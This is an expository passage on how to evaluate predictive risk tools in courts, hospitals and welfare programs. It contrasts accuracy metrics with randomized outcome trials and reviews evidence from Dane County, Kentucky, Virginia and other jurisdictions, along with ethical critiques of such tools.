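Few risk tools meet the two conditions under which accuracy would be enough, so supporters of outcome evaluation conclude that an institution must measure what happens when its staff use the tool. These supporters include Megan Stevenson; Kosuke Imai and James Greiner, who worked on the Dane County trial; and Daniel Byrne's group of biostatisticians at Vanderbilt University.

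Stevenson and Doleac note that courts often adopt risk assessment with the stated goal of reducing jail populations. A high AUC can't confirm that a tool has this effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that a judge's decisions may be unfair even if the tool is fair, for instance if the judge accepts its harsh recommendations for one group and its lenient ones for another.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Patient Outcomes*, Byrne, Domenico and colleagues argue that the FDA, which demands randomized trials of drugs, would never accept the excuses that people tolerate for not running trials of medical AI. They also want studies to compare doctors who use a model with doctors who don't, because that is the difference a hospital needs to know. Many studies instead compare the model with a doctor.

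People who think accuracy is enough complain that institutions hold formulas to a standard unaided judgment never met. Such a trial also addresses that complaint, because its control group consists of decisions made without the tool, so it tests unaided judgment as well.

### Decisions changed times the effect of each change

A score does nothing until somebody acts on it. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, describe the effects of medical risk models as "fully mediated through human decisions." If that is right, anyone who would get the same decision with or without the tool also has the same outcome. The whole effect comes from the other cases:

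Effect of the tool = share of decisions it changes × average effect of those changes on the people concerned

The equation is approximate in practice because tools can have side effects. A hospital alert, for example, may take a nurse away from a patient who has no alert.

Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants, 270 of whom would miss court, and a tool that ranks them well by that risk. The tool recommends that staff phone the 100 highest-scoring defendants before their hearings. Without the tool, staff would phone no one.

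| What happens | Decisions changed | Fall in risk for each person phoned | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the advice and calls work | 10% | 15 points | 15 |
| Staff ignore most of the advice | 1% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Calls don't work | 10% | 0 points | 0 |
| Calls barely help people at the highest risk | 10% | 2 points | 2 |

The AUC is the same in every row. The first factor can also be small in real courts. In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points.

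An accurate tool can even make results worse when it replaces a less accurate way of choosing people. Suppose the county already phones 100 defendants, chosen at random from low-, middle- and high-risk groups of equal size. A call lowers the chance of missing court by 15 percentage points in the middle group, where people tend to forget the date, and by 2 points in the other two. These calls prevent about six missed court dates. If the county instead uses the tool to direct all 100 calls to the high-risk group, the calls prevent about two.

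Health IT Answers' *Lessons About Clinical AI* discusses a randomized trial in which an intervention that included a prediction brought no benefit. It cites the accompanying editorial's point that being able to predict something doesn't mean anyone can do something about it.

### Alerts that undo their own accuracy

Once staff act on a tool's predictions, they change the events it predicts, so even its accuracy becomes hard to measure. For example, an alert might flag 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate, and the AUC would be 0.80, counting ties as half.

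The hospital then switches the alerts on, and nurses respond quickly enough to keep 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 10 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 10%, and the AUC drops to 0.62. The hospital has halved the number of patients who deteriorate, from 60 to 30, but the model would appear to have stopped working in a new validation study.

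Retraining the model on the new records could undo the benefit. The records show that patients like those it flagged deteriorate only 10% of the time, so the new version might stop flagging them, and the nurses would stop coming. A simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems found that using a model can make later, retrained versions perform worse, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). Using one model can also affect models that predict other outcomes. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis, and so prevents some deaths. If the hospital later builds a model to predict death, it will train it on records that reflect the sepsis model's effects.

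*Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a model can harm a group of patients without reducing the model's predictive power. Suppose a model marks 100 patients as unlikely to survive, although 40 of them would survive with treatment. Their doctors trust the model and withhold treatment, so 90 die instead of 60. The extra deaths make the prediction look more accurate.

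A hospital can't tell from monitoring accuracy after launch whether a tool is preventing harm or has gone wrong. To find out, it needs a group of patients whose scores it calculates but does not show to staff. Nobody acts on the hidden scores, so the hospital can still check them against what happens. It can then measure the effect of showing scores by comparing these patients' outcomes with those of patients whose scores staff see. *Real time machine learning alerts to prevent escalation of care* (2024) describes such a trial in four hospital units. Software generated alerts in all the units but sent them only in some. Patients were grouped by the unit that first admitted them, so differences between the units could also explain a difference in results.

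### Ways to build a test

The simplest randomized test assigns access to the score case by case, as the Dane County clerk did with even and odd case numbers. Hospital software can do the same with the last digit of a patient's identifier. An agency can instead randomize workers if the tool requires training or gradually changes their habits, or whole courts or hospitals if the tool changes how a team works. Randomizing larger units leaves fewer of them to compare.

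The agency should treat the control group as it would if it didn't have the tool, which doesn't always mean relying on unaided judgment. Liu and colleagues cite research on the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the manual rules an organization would use without a predictive model. A housing office without a risk score, for example, might give priority to people with certain health needs. A trial that compared the score with no rule could exaggerate the score's benefit to the office.

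An agency that plans to give the tool to every site can randomize the order in which sites receive it. Each month during the rollout, researchers compare the sites that have the tool with those still waiting. They have to allow for changes over time, because more sites have the tool in the later months. Researchers can also compare sites without randomization. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) evaluated a program in which nurses remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and alerted hospital response teams. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, it compared deaths within 30 days at hospitals where the system was operating with deaths at hospitals where it was not.

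If staff strictly follow a cutoff, researchers can use regression discontinuity without withholding anything, though the result applies only near the cutoff. If neither a trial nor a cutoff is available, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation. Researchers write a protocol for the trial they would ideally run, including who is eligible and what action an alert triggers, and reproduce it as closely as they can from existing records. This prevents some mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for the two groups, but it can't correct for differences between the groups that nobody recorded.

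Randomized tests can be quick. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (2019) describes a health system that completed ten randomized quality-improvement projects in one year. Many interventions that staff considered routine turned out not to work, so staff could revise and retest them or spend their time on something else. The program could already pay for itself because more patients took up preventive services. Byrne and colleagues favor a continuous platform trial, which tests several uses of a model at once, drops those that show no promise and adds new ones.

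An agency can build a test like this into a tool's launch. If it can't train everyone in the first month, it can choose at random who starts first and use the others as a control group. A few months may be enough to measure missed hearings or emergency visits, but measuring cancer deaths takes much longer. Some critics object to choosing at random who gets a tool, however short the trial.

### Kentucky's unemployment lottery

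When a program has too few places, assigning them at random can create a trial at almost no extra cost. In 1993 the US set up a program for unemployed people with a high predicted chance of using up their benefits. They had to attend job-search or training services or lose their payments. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) studied the program in Kentucky in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*

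Researchers at the University of Kentucky gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20. Each week, local offices filled their places from the highest score down. If an office had seven places left for ten claimants with a score of 11, a random draw decided which seven had to attend. The other three kept their benefits without attending and became the control group.

The economy was strong, so offices often had room for everyone. The program selected about 83% of 57,779 claimants, and only 286 groups needed a random draw. Black and colleagues report in their 2002 working paper that these draws put 1,236 people in the program and left 745 out. Compared with those left out, the people drawn into the program spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits, received about $143 less in benefits, and later earned over $1,050 more. Much of the effect came from people who stopped claiming when they got the letter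 telling them to attend, before they had received any services.

Everyone in a given draw of this lottery had the same score, so comparing those selected with those who weren't shows how having to attend the service affected people at that level of risk. It doesn't show whether the score was a good way to choose who had to attend. To test that, the state could have had some offices fill their places by score and others at random, then compared the results for all their claimants.

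The draws took place at scores ranging from 6 to 19, so they gave some indication of whether claimants with higher scores benefited more from the program. Black and colleagues found little evidence that they did. The program seemed to help most those who would otherwise have been unemployed for a moderate time. The score did predict how much of their benefits people would use, as intended. People chosen by score used 78.3% of their available benefits, compared with 66.6% for people chosen at random and about 93% for a perfect forecast. A validation study would have found the model moderately successful, even though it did not improve the choice of whom to help.

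### How many cases a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough to distinguish the tool's effect from chance. Nercessian and colleagues give a general formula for the required size. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it simplifies to:

Cases per group ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the base rate and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. With a base rate of 27% and a difference of 3 percentage points, the calculation is 15.7 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.03², or about 3,400 cases per group. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed.

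| Difference to detect | Cases per group, base rate 27% |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 |
| 5 points | 1,240 |
| 3 points | 3,440 |
| 1.5 points | 13,750 |
| 1 point | 30,950 |

A tool that changes few decisions is very hard to test. Even in the phone-call example's best case, the tool changes 10% of decisions and lowers risk by 15 percentage points for those people, so its overall effect is 1.5 points. A county would need about 27,500 defendants to detect that effect reliably. A trial with 2,000 would probably give a null result even though the calls worked.

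One solution is to compare only the people whose treatment the tool could change. If the county scores everyone but phones high scorers in only one group, it can compare high scorers in the two groups. Suppose 55% of them would miss court without a call. The expected difference is now 15 points, and the formula gives about 170 high scorers per group. One defendant in ten is a high scorer, so the county would need about 3,400 defendants in total instead of 27,500. The study of remote nurse monitoring similarly compared only patients who reached the alert threshold. This approach won't work if the tool also changes decisions about people with low scores, for instance by reassuring a judge who would otherwise detain them.

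A trial must also be large when the outcome is rare. Nercessian and colleagues planned a hypothetical trial of breast MRI for women whom the AI model Mirai had flagged as high risk. They assumed 2% would develop cancer and that MRI would lower the rate of advanced cancer, the main outcome, by 30%. The trial would need 20,392 women.

### When one judge sees both kinds of case

Randomizing by case gives the most precise estimate for a given number of cases, but it assumes that a score shown in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this because people try to be consistent. A judge who sees scores in only half of cases may largely ignore them, but might rely on them if they came with every case. The trial would then underestimate the effect of adopting the tool fully.

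In a simple version of their model, a judge's chance of following a recommendation they disagree with rises with the share of cases that come with a score. Suppose the chance is 20% plus 40% of that share, and that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants who get cash bail by 30 percentage points. A judge who sees scores in half of cases follows 40% of these recommendations, and the trial measures a 12-point increase (0.4 × 30). A judge who always sees scores follows 60%, which makes the increase 18 points, so the trial misses a third of the effect.

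A trial that shows scores in half of cases could also overestimate the tool's effect. Judges may be able to respond to only so many warnings, in which case they would follow a smaller share if every case came with a score. Frequent mistakes could likewise make a judge trust the tool less.

Raji and Liu simulated these responses using data from Dane County, where one judge had handled all the cases. In one simulated design, two imaginary judges each saw scores in half their cases. In the other, one judge saw scores in every case and the other judge saw none. The design changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for nonwhite women but made little difference for white men. Because the simulation assumed how judges would behave, it shows how much a trial's design could matter but doesn't measure the error in the real trial.

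Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for effects of one case on another and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test looked for effects of the order in which scored and unscored cases arrived. The overall share of cases with scores would stay at about half whatever the order, so the test would be unlikely to detect whether the judge responded to that share. This is a good point about the test, but it isn't evidence that the judge behaved this way.

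Randomizing by judge avoids this problem but requires more cases, because cases before the same judge tend to have similar outcomes and so each adds less information. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per judge and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between judges. With 100 cases per judge and an r of 1%, the number roughly doubles. The trial with 3,400 cases per group would need about 6,800 per group, or 68 judges in each, which is far more than most counties have.

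Researchers with enough judges can also randomize the share of cases in which each judge sees a score. Some judges might see scores in every case, some in half and some in none. Economists have used similar designs to study job programs, where helping one jobseeker may hurt another's chances. In a court, researchers could use this design to test directly whether judges respond differently when they see scores more often.

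### Models that change during the study

A developer may replace a model before its trial ends. Nercessian and colleagues propose a trial design called BRIDGE, which reuses data from the old model's trial. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's records and keep the results for people both versions flag as high risk. They then recruit mainly people only the new version flags.

The savings depend on how much the two models agree. An earlier model by the same developers flagged 46.6% of the women whom Mirai placed in the top 5% for risk. In a simulation, reusing data from the women both models flagged reduced recruitment from 20,392 women to 10,889 and saved about $2.85 million in MRI costs. A third model, trained to measure breast density instead of cancer risk, flagged only 2.5% of Mirai's high-risk group, so a trial of that model would have saved almost nothing.

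Standard regression discontinuity assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't affect whether another patient gets help, but it can when a hospital adjusts its model or cutoff using recent results. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating how each patient would have scored under the versions of the model and cutoff used for other patients. It then compares patients whose scores would have been similar throughout but who received different care.

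They tested the method on a simulated heart disease prevention program that could take 30% of patients. The program's cutoff began at a 10% risk and rose to about 18% as it adjusted to capacity. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 points at the final cutoff, close to the true figure of 24.7. To use the method, a hospital has to save every version of its model and cutoff and refer patients strictly by score.

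BRIDGE requires the patients, the outcome and the recommended treatment to be similar in the old and new trials. It also assumes that clinicians follow both models' recommendations. If clinicians trusted the new model less than the old one, the reused data would overstate how many decisions the new model changed, and the hospital would need a new trial to measure the actual number.

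## The view that trials are the wrong test

Anyone who runs a trial of a risk tool assumes that it is acceptable for an agency to sort people by predicted risk, that it is acceptable to randomize which officials see the scores, and that the result will be useful elsewhere. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### Whether an agency should use the score at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes both a driving test and a statistical assessment of accident risk. Officials expect 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more licensed teenage drivers, and at first accidents do fall. But neighborhood and wealth predict accidents, so refusal rates differ by race and class. Applicants can't appeal effectively because nobody can tell them why they failed.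 Those who pass assume they are safe drivers and take more risks, which eventually cancels the benefit.

A one-year trial that counted accidents would probably have favored this tool. A longer trial might have detected the change in driving, but counting accidents could not show whether it is fair to refuse a license to a careful teenager from a poor neighborhood.

Predictive optimization is Wang and colleagues' term for making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of their futures. They studied eight such systems, including COMPAS, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. One flaw is the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it. Another is that people can guess which answers will help them. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, includes a question about whether some people must be treated roughly, and a defendant can easily guess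 the better answer. People also need a way to contest a mistaken score, and providing one takes staff time that the tool was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers would not make trials pointless. Wang and colleagues set aside objections to the institutions themselves, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, and ask whether the tools deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. In the version published in 2024, they say that predictive optimization fails by this standard. That is largely a factual claim, and a developer who had to show that good predictions led to good decisions would need an outcome evaluation.

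Critics also complain that the scores rest on outdated data. *Danger Ahead*, by Koepke and Robinson, calls risk estimates "zombie predictions" when they come from records made before bail reform. If a county has since begun texting people reminders of their court dates, a tool built on older records may overstate their risk of missing court, and judges may jail people who would have appeared. The table compares the rates of missed court dates that the developers of a Colorado tool projected with the actual rates in Denver.

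| Risk category | Projected | Denver, 2013 | Denver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 (highest) | 49% | 20% | 23% |

A judge who believed the 49% figure would have thought people in the top category were more than twice as likely to miss court as they actually were. Bail reform probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Colorado's new law dates from May 2013 and the gap was already wide that year. Old data don't always exaggerate risk, either. The PSA's development data implied that 40% of people with the top score would miss court. The actual rate was 30% in the validation data that Koepke and Robinson cite, but 51.5% in the New Mexico felony cases.

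Koepke and Robinson say they do not object to prediction in general. They want courts to use recent local data, keep comparing scores with outcomes, and let the public help decide how scores turn into recommendations. The first two steps amount to better validation. An outcome evaluation is needed to find out whether inflated scores lead judges to jail more people.

Some moral objections would hold whatever a trial found. Koepke and Robinson discuss the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's argument that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for being dangerous than to restrain anyone else who is equally dangerous. If Mayson is right, a judge may not jail a man because he scored high for risk of a new arrest unless the state could also jail an equally risky neighbor who faces no charge. A trial showing that detaining high scorers reduced crime would not weaken this argument, because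 it doesn't depend on whether detention works.

Supporters of trials can accept that a moral argument may settle whether to use a tool. But many critics also say that tools put more people in jail or widen racial gaps. Those claims could be false, so a critic who relies on them has a reason to want a trial. However, a trial subjects real defendants to a practice the critic considers unjust. A result that favors the tool could also strengthen the appearance of scientific objectivity that Koepke and Robinson fear will protect vague ideas of "dangerousness" from scrutiny.

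### Whether chance may decide who gets it

Many people think it is wrong for a defendant's liberty or a child's safety to depend on a lottery. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among qualified applicants for scarce opportunities like college places and research grants, but they doubt that lotteries suit bail, where equal treatment matters more.

Researchers who run trials of risk tools answer that they randomize only what the official sees. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes two trials in Iowa. Polk County assigned people to groups by odd or even booking number, much as Dane County did with case numbers. Linn County used each person's corrections number, so someone arrested twice would be in the same group both times. The judge made the decision in both groups and could treat the PSA as one factor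 among several.

This answer is weaker than it sounds, because a trial would have nothing to measure if the score never changed a decision. The 5.6-point rise in agreement in Dane County would mean that the last digit of a case number determined the type of bail for at least one in 18 defendants.

A better defense is that chance already plays a part. Many courts assign cases more or less at random to strict or lenient judges, which may matter more than whether the judge sees a risk score. If nobody knows whether judges decide better with the score, neither group is getting an option known to be worse. Medical researchers call this condition equipoise, and usually define it as disagreement among informed experts, even if individual experts have firm views. Pretrial tools met that condition in Iowa, where almost a year after the Polk County trial began, Griffin and colleagues had no credible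 evidence that the PSA raised or lowered rates of jailing, missed court dates or new arrests. If later results had clearly favored one group, continuing the trial would have been much harder to justify.

The claim that the official still decides fails when a score has automatic consequences. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) describes a child protection tool that flags children with a predicted risk above 50%. Flagged cases commonly get a closer review and an independent check by a supervisor. Randomizing the flag would therefore randomize how closely the agency examines a family, although staff would still decide whether maltreatment had occurred. If a flag automatically led to a child's removal, researchers would have to justify randomizing removals. Kentucky could justify a binding lottery among claimants because its program had too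 few places, but a court has no comparable reason to assign detention by lottery.

Withholding a score is also harder to defend when staff already use it. Hiding a familiar warning from half of caseworkers seems worse than giving a new one to only half, even if those without it have the same information in both cases. Eiermann thinks trials are usually infeasible where tools are already common and subject to strict policies and ethical constraints. An agency that wants a trial should therefore run it before the tool becomes routine.

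US research ethics rules permit such trials under certain conditions. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, generally requires a review board to find that researchers have minimized the risks and that the expected benefits justify them. Researchers normally need each person's consent, which is hard to get at a hearing soon after an arrest. A board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers can more easily argue that the risk is minimal because a judge still makes the decision. Research that the federal health department funds must meet further conditions if it involves children or prisoners, including people in jail awaiting trial. A county that evaluates its own tool without federal money may fall outside these rules.

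Courts have allowed governments to treat people differently for the sake of an experiment, at least when welfare payments were at stake. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York try out work programs for welfare recipients in selected districts before extending them. Courts protect liberty more strongly. Koepke and Robinson cite the Supreme Court's 1987 ruling in *United States v. Salerno* that detention before trial must be a "carefully limited exception." Choosing at random whom to detain would almost certainly fail that standard. Withholding a risk score from a judge who still holds a full hearing is much easier to defend, unless state law requires the judge to consider a score.

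### What a trial in one place can teach another

Megan Stevenson wants evidence about the effects of risk tools but doubts that trials can show governments how to engineer social change. She argues in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) that most limited criminal justice reforms show little lasting effect in randomized trials.

Stevenson begins with a 2006 survey of 122 trials from the previous fifty years, which tested measures such as counseling, job training, boot camps and intensive probation. Only 29 of the trials (24%) found a statistically significant benefit, and successes were rarely repeated elsewhere. In Minneapolis, arresting suspects after domestic violence calls appeared to reduce repeat incidents, and supporters used the finding to promote mandatory arrest laws across the country. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. A Hawaii probation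 program that punished violations with quick, short jail stays was so successful that at least 160 places copied it, but trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement. Stevenson concludes that social forces usually push people back toward the path they were already on, and that small changes seldom set off larger ones.

The 24% figure does not show that nearly all the programs failed. If none had worked, chance alone would have produced about three significant benefits in 122 trials. Stevenson acknowledges that some of the trials were probably too small, but reasons that even trials with 40% statistical power should have found a benefit about 40% of the time if the programs worked. This is a good argument that many did not work. But we would expect 29 successes if about 57% of the programs worked and the trials had 40% power, or if about 27% worked and the trials had 80% power.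 Both estimates are too high if researchers left failed trials unpublished, which Stevenson thinks is common.

Stevenson's thesis applies to some effects of risk tools more than others. It excludes direct effects, such as food relieving hunger. When a tool leads a judge to release someone, for example, that person immediately spends less time in jail, even if the rest of their life does not change. There is more reason to doubt that the tool will reduce arrests two years later. Stevenson also excludes medicine, where small interventions such as vaccines can have large effects in many places.

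The online magazine Vital City invited about a dozen social scientists to respond. One response, *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, calls Stevenson's core claim correct. Others accepted much of the record but disagreed about its implications. Conversable Economist's *pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) quotes Sherry Glied, who points out that fewer than 2% of drugs that academics investigate in preclinical trials are ever approved for sale, and Aaron Chalfin, who asks why a 5% or 10% improvement should not be enough. Vital City's *Causal Research* recommends faster trials in more settings. In Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026), the economist similarly says that most good ideas will not work, so governments should try many and measure the results.

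These replies make a persuasive case for testing. If most reforms do little, an untested tool probably does little too, and an agency that adopts it has no good way to find out.

The then director of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, argued instead in Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* that a null result may reflect poor implementation, as when lockdowns keep prisoners from attending a work release program. A null result for a risk tool could likewise mean that judges ignored it. But this argument can be used to excuse almost any failure, and an agency needs to know how a tool performs with the staff it has. Stevenson describes a later trial of the Hawaii program that partly tests the argument, because it involved the original judge, who presumably ran the program as intended. Participants failed fewer drug tests and had fewer arrests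 on new charges, but their total arrests and days in jail were about the same as the control group's.

Even a well-run program may not work elsewhere. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that an effect often depends on conditions that are constant within a trial but differ elsewhere. Stevenson quotes their warning that even the direction of an effect can depend on context. This could easily happen with a risk tool. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for 30% of defendants, and judges move halfway from their usual rate toward that figure. In a county where judges normally require cash bail for 50% of defendants, the tool lowers the rate to 40%. In a county where they normally require it for 10%, the tool raises the rate to 20%. Even a perfect trial in one county would mislead officials in the other if they looked only at the average effect.

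Stevenson notes that all empirical research faces this problem, so it is no reason to prefer validation to a trial. A county can compare its judges, decision framework and services with those in the trial, and run a local trial if they differ in ways that matter. Researchers can also study many places at once to measure how much the effect varies. Eiermann did this with a quasi-experiment in 121 counties and found that the effects of child protection tools differed among them.

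### What each objection would rule out

If Mayson is right, the state should not use a tool to detain people as dangerous unless it could also detain equally dangerous people who face no charge. Outdated data are a reason to reject a tool only until someone updates it. The objection to leaving liberty or safety to chance rules out randomization, but an agency could still compare sites as it introduces the tool, or cases on either side of a cutoff. Deaton and Cartwright's argument is only against assuming that a result from one county will hold in another. Stevenson's evidence is a reason to expect small effects and to plan trials large enough to detect them.

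## Evidence from courts, parole and probation

In the early 1980s the criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran an experiment with sixteen judges in Philadelphia's municipal court. Eight, chosen at random, set bail with the help of a grid that combined the seriousness of the charge with the defendant's estimated risk. The other eight set bail as before. Judges with the grid treated similar defendants more alike, but their defendants missed court and were arrested again about as often as the other judges' defendants.

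The experiment covered about 1,900 cases, roughly 120 per judge. If differences between judges accounted for just 1% of the variation in outcomes, each group's 960 cases would provide about as much information as 440 independent cases. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect on missed hearings.

### Prison, probation and parole

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist, and several colleagues reported a much larger trial in 2003. California's prisons use a score to decide how secure a prisoner's housing should be. The researchers randomly assigned more than 20,000 prisoners to the existing scoring system or a new one and followed them for two years. The new system was better at separating prisoners who went on to break rules from those who didn't. Because both groups were scored, the trial couldn't show how either system compared with staff judgment alone.

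Philadelphia's probation department used one of Berk's forecasting models to identify people who were unlikely to commit a serious crime. Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,559 of them to ordinary supervision or to a lighter version, with an office visit about every six months. Over the next year, 16% of the lightly supervised group and 15% of the others faced new charges. The department could apparently move officers to riskier cases with little increase in new charges, although a trial of this size would probably have missed a rise of 3 percentage points. As in Kentucky's unemployment lottery, everyone in the trial had a similar score, so the result doesn't show whether the model identified low-risk people better than a probation officer would have.

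Berk's 2017 study of parole in Pennsylvania is the most encouraging of this group. The state's parole board had begun to receive machine-learning forecasts of whether a prisoner would be arrested again and whether the arrest would be for a violent crime. The board had forecasts for only some cases, and which cases had them was close to random. It released about the same share of prisoners with or without forecasts, but the forecasts seemed to change which prisoners it released. Berk concluded that, on balance, the forecasts reduced arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

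The accuracy view predicts this when a decision has a strong effect. A prisoner whom the board refuses to release can't commit a crime outside prison, so a better ranking should prevent some crimes. The evidence on later arrests is weaker than the evidence on release decisions because it came from a form of regression discontinuity rather than the nearly random comparison. Berk had also developed the forecasts he evaluated.

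### Advice to release in Kentucky

Most court tools advise on bail, where the record is less encouraging. A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions and required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases from before and after the change. Judges would have released 90% of defendants without money bail at the first decision if they had always followed the guidance, but they released 29%.

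A defendant who has to post bail can still get out by paying it, so the share of people who left jail before trial was higher than 29%. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, that share rose from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Full compliance with the law would have raised it by 37 points, to 100%, so the law achieved about a ninth of the possible increase.

Even this small change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests also rose somewhat. Kentucky changed the rules for the whole state at once, so Stevenson had no unaffected courts there for comparison, but judges' decisions shifted so suddenly that the law was the likely cause. The state later switched to the PSA, a tool whose development the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had funded. The foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment-Court* (2014)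 credited the PSA with a 15% fall in pretrial crime. Money bail remained normal, and only 40% of cases in 2018 ended in release without financial conditions, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022).

Alex Albright used the same change in the law to study recommendations, and found that they made judges more lenient in marginal cases. Judges had already been receiving a predicted risk for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began receiving a recommendation, but only for defendants whose risk fell below a cutoff. The predictions were no more accurate than before, so the extra leniency came from the recommendations. A validation study would have shown no change in June 2011, even though that was when the tool began to affect decisions.

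Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky also ran a program called Administrative Release, which automatically released people arrested for certain misdemeanors if they had low risk scores (Albright, 2025). Everyone else still went before a judge. Before the program, judges had usually required money or a promise to pay if something went wrong.

*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2022) found that the program reduced detention by more than 25 person-years a year, with no detectable effect on rearrests before trial. That is about 25 fewer people in jail on an average day, a small number for a whole state. People arrested for minor offenses presumably spent little time in jail anyway. The program shows that a score can reliably reduce detention when nobody has to be persuaded to follow it. But the state had to decide in advance which charges and scores qualified, and it chose low-stakes cases.

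### Tools introduced with other reforms

The economist CarlyWill Sloan and two colleagues studied the introduction of risk scores in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. They compared defendants booked into jail shortly before the scores were introduced with those booked shortly after. With the scores, judges released more people without requiring money bail, and fewer people stayed in jail. Most of the change was among poor defendants. Violent rearrests did not rise, although there were signs of a small increase in nonviolent ones.

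This is better evidence than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, but the study measures the effect of the whole new policy, including any instructions or encouragement judges received with the scores. It also mostly measures early effects, and judges in Kentucky changed their behavior at first too.

In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, researchers could see more clearly which part of a reform had mattered. In 2014, the county replaced its existing risk tool with the PSA and changed other pretrial policies. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county used less money bail and held fewer people in jail than it would have without the reforms. Defendants were no more likely to miss court or face new charges. Fewer pleaded guilty, perhaps because people who are already home have less reason to accept a plea deal.

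Most of the change in release conditions came at a step before staff had completed the PSA report. MDRC, a nonprofit that evaluates social programs, concluded that the information in the report could have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions. If its researchers had looked only at the county's results before and after 2014, they could have credited the PSA with too much of the improvement.

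New Jersey's reform raises the same problem on a larger scale. It took effect in January 2017, almost eliminating money bail and introducing the PSA statewide at the same time. MDRC's *Effects of New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform* describes an evaluation of the tool's use and effects, but no comparison over time can fully separate the tool's effects from those of the law introduced with it. A more recent study, the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), reaches a favorable conclusion about jail reduction in New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio. The reforms there ranged from treatment programs outside jail to a validated risk tool. Such studies can help a county decide whether to copy the whole package, but they are of little use to a county that can afford only the risk tool.

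### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia began using a risk score statewide in 2002 when sentencing people for certain nonviolent felonies. The score was meant to identify low-risk people who could be kept out of prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that it led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter sentences for people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

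Part of the explanation is that judges have long been lenient toward young defendants, whom they consider less to blame. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so age is one of the strongest predictors in the score. Judges stayed lenient toward young defendants even when their scores were high, and so made little use of that predictor.

Judges who seem to predict badly may be pursuing aims other than preventing reoffending. Suppose a judge gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than a 45-year-old with the same record. A researcher who assumes that the judge cares only about reoffending would count that as a mistake, because the 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend. The judge may know this but think that a long sentence would be undeserved, in which case a more accurate score would not change the judge's mind. Bail in New York is an easier case for a prediction tool than sentencing, because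 the law told judges to consider only the risk of missing court, whereas judges have several aims in sentencing.

### The Dane County trial

The best test of a court tool's effect is the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison and has about 540,000 people. The county had been debating race and jail for several years, and campaigners cited figures showing that black people were 5–6% of residents but 48% of those behind bars. Partly out of concern about such disparities, the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and it was unusually willing to test the tool. It began using the PSA in the spring of 2017 and started the trial a month later.

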